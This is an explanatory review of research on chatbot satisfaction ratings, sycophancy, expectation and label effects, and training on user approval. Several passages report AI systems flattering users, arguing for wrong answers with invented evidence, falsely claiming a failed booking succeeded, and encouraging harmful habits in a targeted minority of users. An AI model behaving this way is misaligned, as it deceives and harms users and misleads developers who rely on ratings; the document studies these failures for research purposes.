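*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) reports a set of five studies that included a neutral assistant and a sycophantic one, which affirmed the user's views. In two of the studies, a third assistant challenged those views. GPT-4o wrote the neutral assistant's replies, and a second request to the model removed any validating language. All the assistants had the same instructions on tone and formatting.

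In the longest study, 1,364 people used one of the three assistants or, in a control group, none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which users might be making a mistake, so that agreeing with them could do harm.

People who used the sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and felt more understood than people who used either of the other two assistants. Of the ratings given after each conversation, only feeling understood rose over the three weeks, and it rose more slowly with the neutral assistant than with the sycophantic one. The sycophantic assistant's advantage therefore lasted all three weeks, at least when the assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations. Users might become suspicious if a chatbot that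 remembers last week's plan praises the opposite plan this week.

The "less satisfying" in the paper's title refers to people's contact with other people, not with the assistant. Users of the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but the study could not have detected it from ratings of the assistant.

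In the choice experiment, 500 people each discussed a personal situation with the three assistants, which were labeled only as Models A, B and C. They then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. They made this choice after only three exchanges with each assistant.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice (p = 0.14). Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. People therefore seem to have wanted different things from the conversation, and many chose the sycophantic assistant for reasons other than the quality of its advice.

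Sycophancy raised ratings in these studies but not in Naveed and Fain's, probably because their baselines differed. Ibrahim and colleagues' baseline was GPT-4o with its usual validation removed, while Naveed and Fain's was a model that still had it. The results suggest that people like some affirmation but that current chatbots already give them about as much as they want.

### Disliking disagreement or its wording

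Assistants that challenge users get lower ratings, perhaps because people like being agreed with or because they dislike how the assistant words its disagreement. If the wording is the problem, developers could fix it without making the assistant less accurate.

For personal advice, the evidence suggests that users like being agreed with. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each approving and disapproving reply in two styles, one neutral and machine-like and the other warm and informal, like a message from a close friend. Style had no significant effect on perceived quality or intention to return, whereas approval raised both. But a warm reply can still be tactless, and the experiment did not test a gentler way of telling people that they were in the wrong.

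*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that people enjoyed agreeable chatbots because of the validation, not the facts they presented. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,183 people in the experiment talked to agreeable or disagreeable chatbots that either gave facts or only validated or disagreed with the user. However, validation usually combines agreement with kind words, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

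Some evidence suggests that gentle wording raises satisfaction. Naveed and Fain's soft-sycophantic version could raise concerns if it did so gently, and people were 0.47 points more satisfied with it than with the objective version. But it also agreed with users more, so the gentle wording may not explain the difference.

Tone can also change how people react to agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either adopted the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either complimented the participant or stayed neutral in tone. Participants rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7.

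| | Adopts the user's opinion | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Compliments the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also complimented them and more authentic when it didn't. One participant compared the version that did both to a "yes man". Sun and Wang measured trust and authenticity, not satisfaction, and presenting both sides is milder than disagreeing. The same pattern may therefore not hold for satisfaction with a chatbot that tells people they are wrong.

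People may also rate agreement highly because they take it as a sign of accuracy. Someone who is sure that a four-day week would work has some reason to think that an assistant arguing against it is unreliable. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. But in the choice experiment, people who picked the sycophantic assistant did not find its advice more useful, so this can't be the whole explanation.

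### A test that separates them

To separate the effect of agreement from the effect of wording, researchers would need to vary them independently. Participants would answer factual questions and explain their reasoning, and an assistant would then agree or disagree, either tactfully or bluntly. If someone thought the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, a blunt reply might begin "That's wrong." A tactful one might begin "Many people have heard that, but the wall is too narrow to see from so far away." The tactful and blunt versions would contain the same facts, and all the replies would be about equally long. Suppose average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

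| | Tactful | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Disagrees | 4.2 | 3.5 |

A study that compared only tactful agreement with blunt disagreement would find a gap of 1.0 point. Disagreement lowers satisfaction by only 0.3 points when the assistant is tactful, so tactful wording would remove 70% of the gap. If tactful disagreement had scored 3.6 instead, wording would hardly matter, and the developer would have to choose between challenging users and satisfying them.

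If each person received only one kind of reply, detecting the 0.3-point difference would take 700 people, with 175 in each of the four groups, as in the earlier example of a company comparing two assistants. The researchers should also ask participants whether the assistant agreed with them, since tactful disagreement might get high ratings only because people failed to notice it. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues similarly took neutral replies for approval.

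To separate the effect of agreement from the effect of error, a study would need some participants who are right and others who are wrong. If everyone were wrong, agreeing would always mean giving a false answer, and the researchers could not tell which of the two people were reacting to. With both groups, they could compare an assistant that wrongly agrees with one that correctly disagrees, using the same task and satisfaction scale, which Naveed and Fain could not do.

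After collecting the ratings, the researchers would reveal the correct answers and ask for ratings again. If people had liked agreement because they thought it was accurate, those who had been wrong should now prefer the assistant that corrected them. If they still preferred the one that had agreed with them, they would be choosing agreement knowing it was wrong.

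## How expectations affect ratings

People usually have some opinion of a chatbot before they first use it, formed from a launch announcement, a leaderboard or a colleague's complaint. That opinion can affect their ratings even if the answers stay the same.

### Two opposite effects of high expectations

The standard theory comes from marketing. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), Richard Oliver proposed that satisfaction depends on what a customer expected and on "disconfirmation", the difference between the expectation and the experience. He tested the idea in a field study of flu vaccination. In a simple form,

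satisfaction = constant + a × expectation + b × (experience − expectation)

High expectations pull a person's rating up towards what they expected, but also lower it because the experience falls further short.

Suppose three people use the same chatbot and all experience its answers as a 4 out of 5. The one who expected a 4 rates it a 4. The other two expected something different, and their ratings depend on which effect is stronger.

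| | Expected 5 | Expected 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull is stronger (a = 0.5, b = 0.3) | 4 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 4.2 | 4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 3.8 |
| Disappointment is stronger (a = 0.3, b = 0.5) | 4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 3.8 | 4 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 4.2 |
| Both are equal (a = b = 0.4) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A study that compares only the final ratings measures the net effect of expectations, a − b. If it finds no difference, expectations may still have had two effects that cancelled out.

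Some versions of expectation confirmation theory predict satisfaction using only the difference between expectation and experience. They imply that someone who expects a useless answer and gets one should be as satisfied as someone who expects an excellent answer and gets one. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* mentions this objection and lists alternatives researchers have proposed, such as comparing the experience with what people wanted.

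Outside AI, there is clearer evidence that expectations pull ratings towards them than that unmet expectations lower ratings. A meta-analysis in the dissertation *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* found that consumers' ratings move towards their expectations, although how well they thought the product performed mattered more. According to *Revisiting the expectancy disconfirmation model*, a 2013 experiment on public services by Van Ryzin did not confirm that disconfirmation, the gap between expected and perceived performance, affects satisfaction. FORRT's replication database entry *An Experimental Test of the Expectancy-Disconfirmation Theory of Citizen Satisfaction* lists one successful and one mixed replication of that experiment. But a successful replication would not necessarily support an effect of disconfirmation, since the original experiment did not confirm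 one.

### A chatbot described as better or worse than it was

In July 2026, Morabito and colleagues reported an experiment in which 162 people each used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first saw a page describing the weakest, middle or strongest model in the same family, regardless of which one they would use. The page gave the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. It described a stronger model than the one used to 54 participants, a weaker model to another 54 and the correct model to the remaining 54.

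Participants then worked with the chatbot to recreate a target image, write a message applying for a sales job and make up funny phrases for sets of letters, such as "Your Orientation Lacks Direction" for YOLD. They rated the chatbot on the UTAUT and Godspeed scales before and after the tasks. The average ratings before the tasks were as follows.

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) |
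|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed significantly on both scales. For perceived intelligence, most of the gap came from underselling, since the oversold group did not rate the chatbot significantly higher than people who saw an accurate description did.

After the tasks, ratings fell in the oversold group and rose in the undersold group. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. However, they give only the changes in ratings, not each group's average after use, and they describe statistical tests of the initial ratings and the changes but not of the remaining gap. If the gap did narrow, it ended up smaller than 0.25 points for usefulness and ease of use and smaller than 0.67 for perceived intelligence.

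The groups also used different mixes of models. Overselling meant describing a model as a better one from the same family, which is impossible for the family's strongest model, just as underselling is impossible for its weakest. As a result, 36 of the 54 people in the oversold group used a family's weakest model, while 36 of the 54 in the undersold group used a strongest one. Some of the narrowing may therefore reflect real differences between the models. But if the oversold group still gave higher ratings at the end despite using weaker models on average, the effect of the description would be more impressive.

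GPT-5 scored the finished work from 1 to 5. Scores rose with the strength of the model people actually used (p = 0.003) and did not differ significantly with how the model was described (p = 0.51). Morabito and colleagues then tested what predicted the change in each person's ratings. A β of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor had, on average, a change in ratings half a standard deviation higher.

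| Predictor | β for usefulness and ease of use | β for perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| How far the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |

They conclude that after using a model, "users are still rating the pitch, not the product".

### Whether people were rating the description

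Both strong predictors are self-reports from the same session as the final ratings. Someone who enjoyed the session would probably say that the model met their expectations and was intelligent, and that they had become good at using it. Morabito and colleagues respond that the questions differed in scale, timing and subject, but these differences do not rule out a shared influence such as mood. The meta-analysis of consumer studies also found that disconfirmation and satisfaction are very closely related, so one may predict the other partly because both measure much the same judgement.

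The link was much weaker in *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot. The share of answers that exceeded expectations correlated at only 0.17 with satisfaction with the whole session.

The quality of the work was also hard to measure. Three people scored a sample of it, and the average correlation between their scores was only 0.30. GPT-5's scores also had a correlation of 0.30 with the average human score. Measurement error like this makes real relationships look weaker. If GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and true quality had a correlation of 0.3 with the change in ratings, the expected correlation between GPT-5's scores and the change in ratings would be only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. With 162 people, a β of 0.11 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.27, so a modest effect of quality is still possible.

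Quality may also have affected ratings indirectly, by raising people's confidence. People who produced better work gained more confidence (r = 0.21, p = 0.008), and those who gained more confidence became more favourable towards the model. These correlations do not establish causation.

Participants were also judging a model, not a particular answer. Three tasks are little evidence of whether a model is knowledgeable, so it was reasonable for participants to keep giving some weight to the introductory page, which was accurate as far as they knew. Ratings of a single answer might depend less on the description, since the person can see everything they are judging.

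Morabito and colleagues paired every model with every description, giving nine combinations in each family, so they could estimate how both affected the final ratings. If GPT-5 got much higher final ratings than GPT-3.5 when both had the same description, the model itself affected people's ratings. If GPT-5 got much lower ratings when described as GPT-3.5 than when described accurately, the description also affected them.

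The paper reports that the oversold group still had the better impression of the tool at the end, so the effect of high expectations seems to have outweighed any disappointment. This does not support the paper's warning to companies that overselling a tool could make users less satisfied later. The warning could still be right for people who use a tool for months, which the experiment did not test.

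### Leaderboards that hide the names

Morabito and colleagues also argue that the votes behind public leaderboards partly measure how well companies manage expectations, and they name Chatbot Arena. But in its standard comparisons, Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until the user has voted. Someone who doesn't know which model is which has the same expectation of both, so in Oliver's formula the expectation cancels out:

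satisfaction with A − satisfaction with B = b × (experience of A − experience of B)

A user with high expectations of every chatbot on the site may be disappointed by both answers, but that doesn't favour either. Reputation can still affect ratings when a user recognises a model's style or gets it to reveal its name. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens, because each participant used one named model rather than comparing two anonymous ones.

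The criticism applies better to ratings from people who know the chatbot's name, such as a thumbs up inside a company's own app or a survey about a well-known assistant. Morabito and colleagues want evaluators to hold expectations constant across models, and hiding the models' names already largely achieves this.

### Star ratings and other labels on the chatbot

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 people to choose between two versions of a fictional model, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were really GPT-4o mini. About half also saw energy labels, with an F for the five-star version and a B for the three-star version. The labels raised the share who chose the three-star version from 4.7% to 39.3%.

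Among the 173 people who saw the energy label, median satisfaction was 6.00 for those who chose the five-star version and 5.33 for those who chose the greener three-star version. Klesel and Messer attribute the difference to a placebo effect, in which people were less satisfied because they expected less. This fits the tendency of ratings to move towards expectations, but participants chose their own version, so those who chose the three-star one may have been stricter raters.

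The researchers assigned the energy label at random, so they could avoid this problem by comparing everyone who saw the label with everyone who didn't. The label moved about 35% of people to the three-star version. If three stars lowered satisfaction by 0.67 points, and the label had no other effect on satisfaction, the group that saw the label should be about 0.23 points less satisfied on average. With a standard deviation of 1, detecting that difference with 80% power would take nearly 600 people.

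Labels can also change expectations without changing what people report afterwards. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a small experiment on pointing at targets, people expected to do better when they thought AI was helping them, but their ratings after the task did not differ significantly. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), people had lower human-like trust in a model before talking to it if it was described as Chinese, but it persuaded them about as well as one with a different stated origin. People pointing at targets can see whether they hit them, so a description may influence them less than it would if they were judging whether a chatbot is intelligent.

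### Telling people that AI wrote the text

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest experiment on disclosure. The researchers asked 1,455 members of a hospital system's patient advisory committee to read replies to imaginary patients about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors had written some of the replies and GPT-3.5 the others. Whoever had actually written a reply, the researchers told participants that AI had written it, that a human had, or nothing about its author.

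On a 5-point scale, participants were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the doctors', regardless of the stated author. They were 0.13 points less satisfied when told that AI had written a reply than when told that a human had. When no author was stated, they were about as satisfied as when told it was a human, perhaps because they assumed that a doctor had written the reply.

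The effects of the text and the label did not significantly influence each other, so they can be added. If both replies are labelled honestly, the AI's should score about 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17 points higher than the doctor's. The text mattered more than the label, but the AI's replies also tended to be longer, and longer replies have received higher ratings in other studies. Participants were imagining a patient's situation, and real patients might care more about who had read their message.

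Studies of fiction conflict on whether labeling a text as human- or AI-written affects readers' judgments. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that people choosing between literary texts picked the AI's text 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the researchers had swapped them. If the labels shift choices equally in both directions, people would choose the AI's text about 54.7% of the time without their influence, and the labels move that figure by about 7 percentage points either way, enough to change whether people choose the AI's text more often than the human's. But Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had 254 people each read one short story and found no reliable average effect of the label on enjoyment or perceived creativity. The difference could come from showing one text instead of two, since a label may matter more when people are comparing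 authors. The studies also used different texts, so comparing them cannot show whether this is the reason.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels also made an article seem less accurate to a representative sample of UK adults, though earlier experiments had conflicting results. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested whether people could spot faulty reasoning in comments and found that the stated author changed how much they trusted a comment and how they rated it overall.

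Labeling a chatbot as AI probably adds little because most users already know what they are talking to. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this with 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic assistant. Telling them that it was an AI did not significantly change any of their perceptions. A stronger warning about sycophancy and its effects lowered the perceived quality of the answers by 0.14 standard deviations, slightly less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance they considered meaningful. The stronger warning did not make people feel significantly less understood.

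### Names shown to model judges

A model judge may also rate an answer differently when the answer has a label naming its author. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11.32% without labels to 51.35% when the labels were false. Correct labels raised Claude's preference for its own text from 46.7% to 60%.

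Newer evidence suggests a smaller effect in the opposite direction. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight model judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions with and without the authors' names. Showing the names reduced the judges' preference for their own answers by about a tenth of a place in the ranking. The judges preferred their own answers even when the names were hidden, so hiding names would not remove the preference. They may have been responding to something in the text.

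## What happens when models are trained on user approval

A high rating for a wrong answer misleads whoever reads the ratings. If a developer also trains a model on those ratings, the model learns to give more wrong answers that users like, so a gap between satisfaction and quality can widen with each round of training.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to imitate good example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next:

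1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and people say which they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and can then score any new answer.
3. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from straying too far from its starting point.

Training on user approval can lower answer quality because people may prefer the worse answer or because the reward model may mispredict what people prefer. A larger reward model or more data helps only with the second problem.

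### How much quality a higher rating brings

Write the rating of an answer as

R = Q + E

where Q is its quality and E is everything else that pleases people, such as a warm tone. Across the answers a model might give, let Q have a standard deviation of 1 and E a standard deviation of 2, so answers differ more in how pleasing they are than in how good they are. The average change in quality for each extra unit of rating is the covariance of Q and R divided by the variance of R.

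Suppose a rating R is the sum of answer quality Q, with variance 1, and other influences E, with variance 4. If Q and E are independent, the covariance of Q and R is 1 and the variance of R is 1 + 4 = 5, so quality rises by an average of 1/5 = 0.2 units for each one-unit increase in rating. If Q and E have a correlation of −0.6, their covariance is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2. The covariance of Q and R is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so selecting for higher ratings lowers average quality.

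The simplest way to select is to have the model write ten answers and keep the one with the highest rating.

| | Q and E independent | Correlation of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality per unit of rating | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Gain in rating from keeping the best of ten | +3.4 | +2.5 |
| Change in quality | +0.7 | −0.2 |

Ratings rise in both cases, so a developer who looked only at ratings could not tell them apart. With these standard deviations, selection lowers quality when the correlation between Q and E is below −0.5. If E varied less than Q, selection would not lower quality at any correlation.

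The calculation assumes that the reward model predicts R perfectly, that Q and E follow a joint normal distribution, and that the relationship between Q and E stays the same during training. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a trained model writes answers it rarely wrote before.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that optimising answers for a reward model's score should steadily improve their quality if the model's errors are independent of quality. In their experiments, they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores. The scores the large model gave these answers rose at first but later fell. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that such a fall should not occur if errors are independent of quality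 and extreme errors are rare enough, and suggests that the errors in the earlier experiments depended on quality.

### When agreement earns the higher reward

A negative correlation is most likely when the user is wrong, since the pleasing answer may then be the one that agrees. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases such agreement. For a small amount of training,

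change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting)

where β is the strength of the training and p is the share of answers that already agree with the user's mistake. Agreement rises if agreeing answers earn more on average. It rises fastest when the model agrees half the time. With the same difference in reward, a model that agrees only 1% of the time changes about 25 times more slowly.

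Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The answers that agreed earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Whether a chatbot becomes more sycophantic overall therefore depends partly on what its users ask.

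They also conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. If the conjecture is right, users' ratings bring their mistakes into training along with their knowledge of what they wanted.

### Training that made errors harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people judge a model's answers less accurately after the model is trained on human approval. They used two small models that are now old. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

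Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which option was right. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes per program, and could run the code on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. For each task, they judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which were which.

Three training runs each used a different reward. One used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another used one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The third rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks people had made in a pilot study.

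| Training run | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every run, but correctness barely improved. In the first run, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so their effort had not dropped.

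The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. One such program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness. Correctness then improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, but it doesn't show how typical those rewards were.

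Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the study's training setup was not typical. They found that the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

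Chandna and colleagues repeated the run with the Chatbot Arena reward, using full passages, a newer model and several smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two experiments or have people evaluate the new answers. In the programming experiment, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

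The human results still show that people can get worse at judging a model after it is trained on a reward that doesn't account for correctness. They are weak evidence that RLHF normally has this effect, at least when the reward model has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues do accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that it has already caused problems in a commercial product trained on users' feedback.

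### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and to how recent the model's data was.

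In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company did not publish the weights of the signals or a test without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much users' ratings contributed to the problem.

The tests before release mostly favoured the update. The new model scored well on standard sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

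The trial with users could hardly have corrected errors in the training, because both relied partly on the same kinds of evidence. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users' ratings had pushed the model towards flattery, users who liked flattery would also have made the trial look successful.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users went well. In its first post, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when collecting and using feedback.

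### Training on hearts and thumbs

Meta has published a more detailed experiment of this kind. Users of its chatbot can add a heart to an answer, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight predicted hearts were given relative to rewards for helpfulness and safety. Users were randomly assigned to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

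| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The extra hearts came mainly from role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The answers became more cheerful but not longer, whereas *A Long Way to Go* (2023) had traced most of the reward gains from earlier RLHF to longer answers. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the model also learned to end conversations. In one example, the version with a weight of 0.1 answered a greeting with a farewell. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye in several replies in a row.

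Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, so the fall in helpfulness does not show that users gave hearts to unhelpful answers. They attribute the fall to competition between the rewards, since more training effort devoted to hearts left less for everything else. OpenAI's account of a weakened main signal is similar. The helpfulness score was another reward model's prediction, based on the preferences of expert annotators, so the experiment did not measure how many answers were correct. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

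Average results can also hide harm to a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that it had made the booking, because they could not see the error and rated the reply well. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward this, even when they made up only 2% of users, and it behaved normally with everyone else. It often scored no higher on standard sycophancy tests than it had before training.

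The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat a small group of users differently if it can identify them from their messages. It can't show how many real users would reward harmful answers, because the researchers programmed the simulated users to do so.

### How users rated potentially disempowering conversations

Anthropic has looked for something similar among real users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Examples include confirming a user's belief that they are being persecuted and writing all of a user's messages to their partner. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

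The researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. Many of these users expressed regret, and a typical remark about a message Claude had drafted was "it wasn't me". But ratings were still above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. As with the wrong answers in earlier experiments, people gave the chatbot lower ratings for harm they had noticed.

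These ratings came only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a more cautious reply. Some may have had good reason to be pleased. For example, a user who struggles to write a difficult message may want the chatbot to write it. The classifier also measured a risk, which may never have led to harm.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, they selected the answer the model scored highest out of up to 32. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore didn't correct the problem, though it also didn't amplify it as users' raw ratings might have.

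### What approval teaches, and what to measure with it

Ratings also carry information that developers need. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, new users who gave a larger share of hearts or thumbs-up on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, and those who gave more thumbs-down were less likely. This is some evidence that the ratings reflect more than a passing mood, although people can also return to a chatbot for bad reasons. On most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, the reward models, which had learned from preferences, favoured responses that corrected the user. Without any such signal, a developer could easily train a model that scores well on tests but is tiresome to use.

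The evidence suggests five measurements to make alongside approval.

| Measurement | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Correctness on questions with known answers and on real tasks | Ratings rise while accuracy stays the same or falls |
| Share of wrong answers that people accept, before and after training | Errors become more convincing |
| Agreement with users who state something false | The model becomes sycophantic |
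| Behaviour towards small groups, such as users who seem dependent on the chatbot | The model treats a few people badly and the average hides it |
| Users' ratings weeks later, once they have seen the results | Users come to regret advice that they first liked |

The first three should use questions and evaluators that played no part in training. Otherwise, the model may have learned to score well on the tests too. Developers also need to decide before testing how large a fall in correctness or rise in sycophancy would stop a release, since good approval figures will make any warning easier to dismiss.

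## When users are better judges than evaluators

When users and evaluators disagree about an answer, the evaluators may be the ones who are wrong. The argument for trusting users runs as follows:

1. An answer is good to the extent that it serves the user's purpose.
2. The user knows that purpose better than anyone else.
3. The user can tell whether the answer serves it.
4. Therefore, the user's satisfaction rating is a better measure of quality than an evaluator's score.

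The premises don't quite support the conclusion, because ratings also vary with a chatbot's tone and reputation. The argument needs a further premise that ratings reflect little besides the user's judgement of the answer. The third premise, however, is stronger than necessary, because the user only has to judge more reliably than the evaluator. A user who is right 70% of the time is the better judge if the evaluator is right 60% of the time.

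### Four requests

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a short poem for a friend who is retiring. The poem is good if it suits the friend, and she knows his sense of humour. She may misjudge what he will like, but a poetry critic who has never met him is more likely to. The critic might object to trite rhymes that the friend would enjoy.

A programmer who asks for a bug fix knows what the program should do and can run the new version. However, colleagues may have to maintain the code, so the first premise should cover their purposes too. The third premise holds only for faults that appear when the programmer runs the program.

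The third premise fails for drug interactions. Someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. The combination raises the risk of bleeding. If the chatbot says it is safe and no bleeding follows, this person may never learn that the advice was bad.

A pharmacist is better placed to judge answers about medication, but professional evaluators also disagree. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience compared answers from physicians and an early version of ChatGPT to 70 medication questions. Each preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. They found factual errors in 45.7%, 32.9% and 55.7% of the chatbot's answers, but agreed poorly on which answers were wrong (Krippendorff's alpha 0.49), so their error counts were less dependable than their comparisons.

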